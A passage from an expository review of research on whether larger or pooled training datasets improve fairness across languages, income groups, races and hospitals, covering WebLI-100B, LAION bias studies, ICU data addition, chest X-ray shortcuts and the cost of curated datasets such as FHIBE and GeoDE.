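Wang and colleagues also tested each model partway through training, which, with the equal-compute design, allows a check they do not discuss. After 10 billion training examples, the model with 10 billion pairs has just finished its first pass, so neither it nor the model with 100 billion pairs has repeated any data. Since the smaller dataset is a random tenth of the larger one, the two models have seen equally varied data and should perform about equally well. Any benefit from the larger dataset should appear only afterwards, when the model with the smaller dataset starts to repeat pairs.

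| Training examples seen | Telugu captions, 10 billion pairs | Telugu captions, 100 billion pairs | Geolocation, 10 billion pairs | Geolocation, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7.9% | 7.5% | 29.4% | 35.2% |
| 10 billion | 16.2% | 17.5% | 37.2% | 42.2% |
| 33 billion | 23.0% | 27.4% | 40.9% | 44.6% |
| 100 billion | 26.9% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

These are accuracies for the H model, with geolocation measured on Dollar Street. In Telugu, the two models start level, as expected, and then the one with more varied data pulls ahead by nearly eight points, so this gain looks real. In geolocation, the model with the larger dataset is already almost six points ahead after 3 billion examples, when its data has no advantage, and its lead never grows beyond that. The B and L models also show early leads, though smaller ones. Something other than the amount of data must therefore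 have produced most of the geolocation lead, which is the paper's best-known result. The cause could be luck in the training runs or a 10% sample that was not quite random.

The gain in Telugu also appeared only after a lot of training. A builder who can train on only 10 billion examples would gain almost nothing in Telugu from the larger dataset.

### Poorer homes and the label "Male"

Naming an object in a kitchen, such as the stove, is closer to what people want from a model than guessing which country the kitchen is in, but more data helped little with naming objects. With ten times the data, the H model's error on Dollar Street fell from 48.6% to 47.4%, while the L model's rose from 48.1% to 49.0%.

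The averages also don't show which groups benefit. In homes with an income below about $200 a month, the H model named 32.3% of the objects correctly after training on 1 billion pairs, 33.9% with 10 billion and 34.1% with 100 billion. A hundred times as much data therefore raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the group with the worst results. In the richest homes, the model named 64.5%, 66.9% and 66.1% correctly. The gap between the two groups was about 32 points with both the smallest and the largest dataset. From 10 to 100 billion pairs, the gap narrowed slightly for the B and H models and widened slightly for L.

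On GeoDE, the accuracy gap between the best and worst regions narrowed at all three model sizes when the dataset grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs. For the H model, it fell from 3.0 to 2.7 points, but that model already recognised more than 93% of the African photographs, so the gap was small from the start. Wang and colleagues report that scale reduces performance disparities, which is right for regions but doubtful for income groups.

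They also had the models choose whether "Male" or "Female" better fitted random ImageNet pictures. An unbiased model would choose each label about half the time. The models chose "Male" about 85% of the time, and dataset size made no consistent difference (86.8%, 85.0% and 86.6% for H). Larger datasets did not weaken the models' links between gender and occupation either.

We would expect this from the sampling argument about Reddit in the previous section. The main problem for a rare language is too few examples, so more data helps. But web text tends to treat men as the default, so a sample a hundred times larger from the same source would have the same bias.

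Even the gains in coverage may disappear after further training. Wang and colleagues connected their L vision networks to PaliGemma, a model that writes text about images, and fine-tuned the combined model on a range of tasks. In one of their two setups, the average score on multilingual tasks was 66.9 with 1 billion pairs, 66.0 with 10 billion and 67.0 with 100 billion. A developer who plans to fine-tune should test whether the larger dataset still makes a difference afterward.

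### Maori, at one pair in 100,000

Telugu accounts for 0.036% of WebLI-100B and Maori for 0.001%, based on the declared language of each web page. The three datasets therefore contain about 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 Maori pairs.

The L model learned almost nothing from a million pairs. Given a Maori caption and asked to find the right picture among 3,600, it failed 99.7% of the time with the smallest dataset and 99.6% of the time with the other two. Random guessing would fail 99.97% of the time.

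Part of the reason is the equal-compute design. If Maori is 0.001% of the data and training lasts for 100 billion examples, the model sees a Maori example about a million times, whichever dataset it uses. With the smallest dataset it sees 10,000 pairs a hundred times each, and with the largest it sees a million pairs once each. The larger dataset makes the Maori examples more varied but not more frequent, and a million examples scattered among 100 billion may be too few to learn a language from.

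Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven low-resource languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) to 1% of the training examples and left the remaining 93% in its original proportions. Maori then supplied a billion of the 100 billion examples, so the model trained on each of the million Maori pairs in the largest dataset about 1,000 times, and on each of the 10,000 in the smallest about 100,000 times.

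| Error of the L model, finding an image from its caption | Share of original data | Before, 100 billion pairs | After, 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maori | 0.001% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 83.0% | 80.2% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 80.0% | 79.2% |

Swahili and Filipino improved a great deal, but Hindi, which was already at about a quarter of a percent, hardly changed. Maori accuracy rose from 0.4% to 3.8%, which is still too low to be useful. The rebalanced model reached 3.7% in Maori with 10 billion pairs, so having ten times as many distinct pairs added only 0.1 points. Repeating the same web pages does not fix whatever keeps Maori accuracy low, and neither does crawling more pages in the same proportions. Maori speakers would need somebody to collect or write material for them.

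Rebalancing raised error only slightly in the other languages. With the largest dataset, the L model's error on the caption test, averaged over both directions, fell from 75.0% to 70.1% in low-resource languages and rose from 45.4% to 45.8% in the others. Its ImageNet error rose from 28.5% to 28.8%.

Rebalancing the 10 billion pairs gave a low-resource error of 72.0%, lower than the 75.0% from 100 billion pairs in their natural proportions, and it required no new data. A builder who wants more data to improve results in languages like Swahili should try changing the proportions first.

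### Five billion pairs, filtered and unfiltered

Builders rarely train on raw web data, so Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of quality filtering. They made three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. They used CLIP to select the pairs whose text and image matched best for the first, and a classifier they trained to judge matches for the second. The third was a random sample. The errors below come from L models trained for 30 billion examples.

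| Test | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Western-centric tests | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| GeoDE, naming objects in Africa | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |

The CLIP filter improved the Western-centric average by about one point and made geolocation worse by ten. This loss is twice the unexplained lead in the main experiment, so it is less likely to be chance. The results mostly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that filters hurt diversity and fairness. But the classifier lowered the error in naming Dollar Street objects, and the CLIP filter reduced the skew toward one gender label in the models' choices. After 30 billion examples, the model trained on the random sample split its choices 81 to 19, compared with 64 to 36 for the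 model trained on CLIP-filtered data. The filtered model was also more balanced at every earlier checkpoint. A filter can apparently remove pictures of distant places while also reducing a gender skew.

Restricting the data to English also had a large effect. After 33 billion examples, an L model trained on 10 billion unfiltered pairs in all languages had an ImageNet error of about 31%, compared with 24% for one trained on the random English sample at a similar point. The model trained on all languages did better at geolocation, with an error of about 64% compared with 73%. The datasets differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but the choice of languages seems to affect these tests at least as much as adding a few billion pairs would.

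### LAION-400M against LAION-2B

Some researchers argue that larger datasets do active harm. Their evidence comes mostly from LAION-400M and LAION-2B. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B and has 2.32 billion pairs.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They used Pysentimiento, software that scores text for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B captions. They report a relative increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure that allows for sampling error. In absolute terms, the share rose by about one caption in 2,000. Because LAION-2B is also larger, the estimated number of flagged captions rose from about 1.2 million to 8 million.

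The detector is imprecise. It scored one of the paper's own examples, a plea to a man to burn his trousers, as aggressive. More importantly, size alone cannot change the share of hateful captions, because a random tenth of a dataset has the same share as the whole. If the share changed, the larger dataset must have come from different pages or passed through a different filter. Birhane and colleagues suggest both explanations. LAION's builders had relaxed the filter between the two datasets, lowering the minimum CLIP similarity from 0.30 to 0.28.

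#### Who gets called a criminal

Birhane and colleagues then tested models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trained CLIP-style networks on both datasets. They used the Chicago Face Database, which has photographs of 597 people who consented, were paid and stated their own race and gender. All wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression. For each face, the model had to choose between the correct caption, "human being", and seven that nothing in the photographs could justify: animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

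The L/14 network, which has 428 million weights, labelled 14.0% of Black men "criminal" after training on LAION-400M and 77.4% after training on the larger LAION-2B. For Black women, the share rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The share of all faces it labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, rose by 1.5 points.

A follow-up paper, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), examined 14 published models. In two smaller networks, B/16 and B/32, however, more data made the label "criminal" less common. The table gives the share of men who received that label with LAION-400M and with LAION-2B.

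| Network | Black men | White men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 89%, then 49% | 63%, then 27% | 26, then 23 |
| B/32 | 99%, then 80% | 89%, then 33% | 10, then 46 |
| L/14 | 12%, then 77% | 8%, then 61% | 4, then 16 |

The effect of more data differed by group as well as by model size. In B/32, the label became less common for both Black and White men, but White men benefited far more, and the gap between the two groups more than quadrupled. In L/14, the label became far more common for everybody, including White men.

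The headline result for L/14 also depends heavily on the choice of captions. Averaged over checkpoints, its share of "criminal" answers for Black men rose by 63 points, but "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by one, so the model replaced one insult with another. In B/32, the answers for Black women moved the other way, with "criminal" down 69 points and "suspicious person" up 62. L/14's clearest losses were for White and Latina women, whose share of "human being" answers fell by 56 and 41 points.

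Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changing the labels or the wording of the captions could "trivially" reverse such results, and that batch size and the length of training probably played a part. The names of the OpenCLIP checkpoints indicate that the LAION-400M models were trained for up to 32 passes, or about 13 billion examples, while the LAION-2B L/14 model was trained on 32 billion. The paper still attributes the harm directly to dataset scaling, but its design can't establish this because the comparison combines more data with a looser filter and more than twice as much training.

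#### A second test with other captions

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenCLIP models trained on the same two datasets, with about 11,000 portraits from a collection called FairFace and 4,934 photographs of people in everyday scenes from one called PATA. They tested for links with crime, with coldness towards others and with lack of assertiveness. Their measure is the relative difference between two groups,

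$$S = \frac{\max(p_A, p_B)}{\min(p_A, p_B)} - 1$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of each group that receive a harmful label. If the model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, *S* is 0.5.

They write that with LAION-2B "every measured bias metric moves in the wrong direction", but their own results do not support this. Across two network sizes, two photo collections, three traits and two kinds of group (gender and race), bias got worse with more data in 14 of 24 comparisons and better in 10, which is close to chance. Their abstract also reports better gender fairness with LAION data than with OpenAI's, while their results section reports the reverse. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) nonetheless repeats the LAION-2B finding as a doubling of gender skew.

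The racial skew in crime labels changed more consistently. For the L/14 network, it rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on PATA, the same direction as the wider gap that Birhane and colleagues found. But the model applied the label to only 3% of the FairFace portraits with either dataset, so a few portraits can change the ratio a lot. L/14 networks trained on LAION-2B labeled 3% of people as criminals in one test and 77% of Black men in another. The pictures and the available captions account for at least some of the difference, and a builder who ran only one of these tests would badly misjudge the model.

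Wang and colleagues compared random samples of a single dataset at equal compute, but neither team did, so the LAION results do not show that dataset size causes prejudice. They do refute the idea that more data reliably reduces it, and they are a good reason to test every new model for such labels.

### Faithful copies of human prejudice

More data could still make some biases worse. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements that people make from faces, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. The larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of its judgements resembled that of human ones. This fits the scaling law if the model is learning what people write rather than what is true. A model trained on more data would then learn people's prejudices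 more precisely, including the subtle ones.

The make-up of the data should therefore matter more than the amount. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached a similar view from 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, and Al Sahili and colleagues also considered the source of the data more important than its size.

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision*, make a more hopeful claim than the LAION studies, but both can be right because they concern different kinds of training. A model trained without supervision has no captions or labels, so it cannot learn to link a face with the word "criminal". CLIP-style models learn from the captions in which such links occur. Uncurated images may therefore give a model wider experience of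 the world, even though uncurated captions also teach it what people say about one another. The 2022 claim is also about using uncurated images, not about using more of them. Wang and colleagues cite the paper among studies suggesting that common ways of improving a dataset can narrow its cultural range, and their own filtering results suggest the same.

### Text models

Recent evidence on text-only models is more limited, and most of it concerns larger models rather than larger datasets.

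*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on scaling and concludes that scaling does not help all groups at the same rate. It describes a 2025 experiment in which the amount of data stayed fixed and the gap between some varieties of English and others widened as the model grew. The experiment reverses the WebLI-100B design, and its result suggests that unequal data is not the only cause of unequal results.

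*DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models can recognise and write dialects of English. Performance rose with model size until it levelled off among the largest models. Smaller models tended to assume a well-documented dialect, such as standard American or British English, whatever the speaker had used. In short conversations, a builder could easily mistake a model that ignores minority dialects for one that understands them, because a few sentences are often valid in several dialects, including the one the model assumes.

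The effect of model size on performance gaps between languages varies by model family. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) tested models from several developers as ticket-buying agents in different languages. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and one branch of Alibaba's Qwen3, the largest models performed more evenly. In another branch of Qwen3 and in two other families, accuracy became less even as the models grew.

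None of this shows what ten times as much web text would do for speakers of a particular dialect. Testing that would take a text version of the WebLI-100B experiment that trains models on random samples of one corpus, with equal compute, and reports results separately for each group.

### Which kinds of fairness improve with size

The evidence supports different expectations for different measures. The image-text results carry most of the weight.

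| Measure | Likely effect of ten times more data from the same source |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in languages with millions of examples, such as Telugu | Clear improvement, if training is long enough |
| Accuracy in languages with very few examples, such as Maori | Almost none |
| Gap between world regions in naming objects | Slight narrowing |
| Gap between rich and poor homes in naming objects | No consistent change |
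| Treating men as the default | None |
| Linking occupations with gender | None |
| Labelling people as criminals, by race | Unpredictable, and highly dependent on the test |
| Share of hateful captions | None, unless the sources or filters change |
| Number of hateful captions | About ten times as many |

Larger datasets, then, mainly improve coverage, and only for groups already reasonably well represented in the source. A builder who hopes for more can test this at low cost before collecting any data, by training small models on random samples of 1%, 10% and 100% of the existing data, with the same number of training examples for each, and measuring the error separately for every group that matters. If a group's error falls from 1% to 10% and again from 10% to 100%, more of the same data will probably help that group. If the error stays flat, as it did for Maori speakers and the poorest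 homes on Dollar Street, the money is better spent on different data.

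## Deciding whether to add another source of data

Adding data from another source, such as a second hospital, another country's records or another team's collection, makes the training set larger but can make the model worse for a particular group. The new examples may differ from the group's own, so the model learns patterns that do not hold for that group. This is called distribution shift. Pooling can also create a misleading correlation that neither source contained alone. For example, if two hospitals use different scanners and one sees more pneumonia, a model trained on data from both can use the type of scanner to predict the disease.

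### A group's own examples and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates what a group gains from its own examples from what it gains from the dataset as a whole:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples from group *g*, and *n* is the total across all groups. The constant σ<sub>g</sub>² sets how much error only the group's own examples can remove, and the exponent *p* sets how fast they remove it. The constants τ<sub>g</sub>² and *q* do the same for the whole dataset. The last term, δ<sub>g</sub>, corresponds to ε in the scaling law. The formula is an approximation and applies only once a group has some minimum number of examples.

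In an invented case, σ<sub>g</sub>² is 1, τ<sub>g</sub>² is 0.5, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, and δ<sub>g</sub> is 0.

| Training set | Examples from the group | All examples | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.037 |
| With 90,000 more from other groups | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.033 |
| With 1,000 more from the group itself | 2,000 | 11,000 | 0.027 |

The 1,000 examples from the group reduce the group's error nearly three times as much as the 90,000 examples from other groups do. Even unlimited data from other groups could not bring that error below 0.032.

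Real datasets vary in how much each term matters. Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to five datasets. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, only the number of examples from the group itself mattered, while the total mattered more for book reviews. In photographs of skin lesions, images of older patients improved the model's performance on patients under 55, but images of younger patients did little to improve its performance on older ones.

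The formula also gives the mix of groups that minimises average error. If the groups differ only in size and *p* is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. So a builder who cares only about the average still has a reason to over-represent small groups. Exact balance is rarely necessary, though. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated accuracy for thousands of mixes of four groups in a simplified mathematical model. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%.

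Estimating the constants for a new dataset is harder. Rolf and colleagues tried it with a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used the fitted formula to choose the mix for a larger dataset. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

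A builder who plans to fine-tune a pretrained model can get a rougher answer without running a pilot. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on them. The distance between the two groups in the pretrained model's internal representation, measured among examples with the same correct answer, predicted this difference. By this measure, the type of image looked like a higher priority for balancing than gender or race in two large radiology models. Balancing the type of image raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing gender or race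 had little effect. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse such results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups, and that a coarse split such as white and non-white can hide differences within each half.

None of the terms in Rolf and colleagues' formula can rise as data is added, so the formula cannot describe a source that makes a model worse, but they found such a source in their own data. Of 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study, SONIC, in which every lesion was benign. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign one. Leaving out SONIC raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

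### Twelve intensive care units

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied the dilemma that adding a source provides more examples, but also different ones. They used eICU, a database of 200,859 intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals, and chose 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. They trained models to predict which patients would die, first on 1,500 records from one hospital and then on those plus records from a second hospital. They tested each model on 400 patients from the first hospital.

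Adding data from a second hospital could help a lot or do slight harm. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Whether adding data helps also depends on whom the model is for. Shen and colleagues used census data to predict people's income, first with 4,000 records from South Dakota and then with 12,000 more from California. The added data made logistic regression 2.5 percentage points less accurate for South Dakotans, and its lowest accuracy for any racial group fell by 3.5 points. But on a test set drawn from all the sources, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.4%.

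#### A test for choosing sources

To choose among hospitals, Shen and colleagues propose training a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will work. For each record *x*, the classifier gives a probability *s*(*x*) that it came from the candidate. The score is the average over the candidate's *m* records:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(x_i)$$

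A score near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the hospitals, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The builder adds the hospitals with the lowest scores. Scoring takes little data, since scores from 100 records agreed closely with scores from 2,000.

At hospital 199, the method worked for overall performance. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Across all pairs of hospitals, however, the score had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race were even weaker predictors.

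The method was unreliable for the worst-off group. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, even though overall AUC improved there. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the inconsistency. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and two more wrong predictions could cause a drop of that size.

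#### Which patients benefit

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same 12 hospitals to measure how adding data affected each ethnic group. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for White and Black patients, but nearly all additions reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding more patients from a group, or a higher share of them, did not reliably help that group. The similarity score from 2024, recalculated for each group, did not predict the gains either.

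This seems to contradict Rolf and colleagues' formula, but the formula assumes that a group's new examples resemble its old ones. Black patients at another hospital may have different illnesses, treatments and death rates.

The mean discrepancy did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that does. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts 4%, at least 6% of its answers must be wrong, so the relationship is partly arithmetic. A builder can calculate the discrepancy only after training on the enlarged dataset, and by then could measure the group's accuracy directly. The discrepancy is more useful for diagnosis, because a large one suggests that the model has learned the wrong death rate from the new source.

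Calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed outcomes, is a natural remedy. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy after adding data from the best and the worst available hospitals.

| Patients | Best hospital | Best, with calibration | Worst hospital | Worst, with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
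| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

In Tan, Shen and Chen's figures, calibration made the worst outcome worse for everyone except White patients, although they conclude that it improves both the best and the worst outcomes. The decline may have occurred because they calibrated on 200 records, which would include few patients from the smaller groups. Choosing a good hospital mattered more than calibrating after a bad choice.

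### How a second hospital creates a shortcut

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding data could do harm even when it came from a hospital where the model would be tested. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, about 650,000 images in total, and nine labels such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on both collections. The groups were the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital, not demographic groups.

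Adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the total number of images was kept constant, it did so in 51%, so some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of images in the MIMIC collection, about five times the 1.3% rate in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the collections are pooled, networks can easily recognise which one an image came from. Using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray, one network could distinguish images in MIMIC and one other collection from those in the remaining two with 99.6% accuracy.

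Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If *r* is the share of patients with pneumonia, the odds that a patient with this shadow has the disease are

$$20 \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The same shadow on a chest X-ray has a 59% probability of being pneumonia at MIMIC's rate of the disease and a 21% probability at NIH's. A network trained only on MIMIC would diagnose pneumonia in both places. A network trained on both collections can recognise that an image came from NIH and classify a patient with the same shadow as healthy. Using the source this way lowers the average error, so training reinforces it, but more sick patients at NIH go undiagnosed.

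The accuracy changes fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. The harm also tended to be greater when the added hospital had a much lower rate of the disease, as with the all-benign SONIC images. However, these networks were not close to clinical use, as their median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%.

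The usual remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. This balancing beat pooling all the data in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images.

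The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes similar shortcuts in robots to training sets pooled from many separate collections, each with little variety.

### From hospitals to the web

Adding a source should harm a web-pretrained model less than these medical models, because it is far larger and can learn different patterns for different sources, and because people use it for many tasks in many places. Even in the intensive care study, a small neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 after Shen and colleagues added data from the three least similar hospitals.

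Web sources are recognisable too, which is one of the conditions for a shortcut. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish three corpora that different teams had extracted from Common Crawl with similar filters. It identified the right corpus for 74.8% of texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) applies the same kind of test to individual images from large datasets, including LAION.

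Mansour and Heckel also trained small language models on seven such corpora separately and on an equal mixture of all seven, using 3.2 billion tokens each time. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text from C4, the model trained on the mixture scored 32.8 and the one trained only on C4 scored 30.5. On Paloma, a benchmark covering many kinds of text, the mixture model scored 41.2 and the best single-corpus model scored 42.2. As with South Dakota and California, mixing made performance slightly worse on the original source but better more broadly.

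Sources can also interfere with each other in larger language models. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models with known training mixtures. Mathematical text was associated with better programming performance, while books and encyclopedias interfered with programming. A source interferes when it reduces error more slowly than the same amount of average data would, so it wastes part of a fixed training budget but doesn't necessarily make the model worse. The evidence is mostly observational, although Hamidieh and colleagues also trained models on mixtures that they predicted would do well or badly, and the models ranked as predicted.

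Fine-tuning is closer to the hospital experiments because the datasets are smaller and the tasks narrower. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) examines mixtures of tasks for fine-tuning language models to follow instructions, and reports that one interfering type of task can cancel the benefit of all the others. Similarity between tasks was a poor guide to which ones to include, as similarity between ethnic groups was in intensive care, and measuring each task's effect worked better.

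The 43% figure therefore has little bearing on web-scale pretraining, where an unhelpful source is more likely to waste computing power than to cause a large loss. But these text studies report results by task and type of writing, not by group of people. The LAION comparisons do report results by group, but their extra data came with a looser filter and longer training. A direct test would add one source to a web corpus, keep everything else the same and report the results by dialect, region or ethnicity.

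### Before adding a source

A builder can check most of this cheaply, and the early steps need only a small sample of the new data.

1. Decide where the model will be used and which groups matter there, then set aside test examples for each group. Seven patients are too few to show whether a new source helped or hurt them.
2. Compare how common each label is in the old and new data, separately for each group. A large difference, such as 6.8% against 1.3% for pneumonia, is the clearest warning in these studies.
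3. Train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it succeeds easily and the label rates also differ, the model has a shortcut available. A good similarity score is a reason to test a source, but not enough to accept it.
4. Train with and without the new source, several times each, and compare the results for every group. Include one run in which the enlarged dataset is cut back to its original size, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of different data.
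5. If there are many candidates, add the one that helps most and then test the rest again. With 11 hospitals, this takes at most 66 comparisons, while trying every combination would take 2,048.
6. If a group gets worse, match the label rates and retrain, then compare the result with the original dataset as well as with the unbalanced pool. If the original still wins, leave the source out and collect more examples from the group itself, in the setting where the model will work.

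For pretraining, the comparison in step 4 has to use small models, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that such experiments can mislead unless the builder controls how often data repeats. Suppose a source of one billion tokens will supply 10% of the training data. A pilot run of 10 billion tokens would use the source once, but a full run of a trillion would use it 100 times. To match the full run, the pilot should take only 10 million tokens from the source and use them 100 times.

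## Building a small curated dataset

When no existing source covers a group well, someone has to collect new material. Sony AI paid people around the world for photographs of themselves to build FHIBE. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people in six regions to photograph everyday objects. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) gathered licensed documents for the *GPT-NL Public Corpus* to train GPT-NL, a Dutch language model.

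| Dataset | Size | Coverage | Cost | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people | 81 countries and areas, with 45% of images from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania | About $760,000, plus staff time | Testing models, and training tools that detect or reduce bias |
| GeoDE | 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object | Six regions in roughly equal shares | About $67,000, plus staff time | Machine learning, including training |
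| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36 billion Dutch tokens, plus English, German, Danish and code | Mostly government, court and archive documents | No figure given; the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs paid | Any use, including commercial, with credit to the source |

The GPT-NL corpus is small for a language model's training data, but ten full-time readers would still need about 126 years to read the Dutch part. Its builders therefore judged each collection as a whole and read samples from it.

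Communities can also build datasets for themselves. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has collected Māori speech and trained its own speech recogniser on it.

### Choosing the categories

Ramaswamy and colleagues wanted to collect pictures of objects that look different in different parts of the world, but identifying those objects takes a geographically diverse dataset, which is what they were trying to build. They instead used an existing collection of web photographs to find, for each region, which objects a model recognised much less well when it was trained without pictures from that region. Footstools were one example.

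They also merged temples, mosques, churches and chapels into "religious building". This makes it easier to collect equal numbers of images everywhere, but nobody can use the merged label to check whether a model mistakes a mosque for a church. Clearer instructions also helped, because workers sent in too few images of stoves until they were told that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted.

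Zhao and colleagues interviewed dataset builders, some of whom used categories they thought were wrong. One used a single category for Asia despite knowing how varied it is. Two others pointed out that medical data usually records gender as male or female, which leaves out everyone else.

In a dataset of pictures of people, the most important choice for fairness is who labels each person's identity. Many builders of web image datasets have had annotators guess a stranger's race and gender from a photograph, but Xiang and colleagues asked the people in the pictures. They asked for pronouns because gender identity can be more sensitive, and for ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. Checkers could add their own opinion of visible traits such as hair type, but they could not overwrite the subject's answer.

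Nobody can verify a self-reported identity from a photograph, and a model responds to what is visible, so the FHIBE team recorded visible traits as well. Three face-verification models were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the recorded traits helped Xiang and colleagues trace this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer who knew only the pronouns might have collected more photographs of women instead of making the model more robust to changes in hairstyle.

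### 700 combinations with 14 images each

Four gender categories, five ancestries, five age bands and seven regions make 700 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 images has about 14 for each. If a model gets about 90% of a group's images right, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{14}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 percentage points either way. This would put the upper limit at an impossible 106%, because the formula is crude for small samples. The Wilson interval, which handles them better, runs from about 65% to 98%. Comparing two such groups is harder still, since their measured accuracies would have to differ by about 22 points before the builder could rule out chance.

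A three-point margin requires 384 images per group, so the 700 combinations would take about 269,000 images. Sony AI spent an average of $10.75 on each image it collected and kept about one in 2.8. At that rate, 269,000 usable images would cost around $8 million, not counting legal work, quality checks and salaries.

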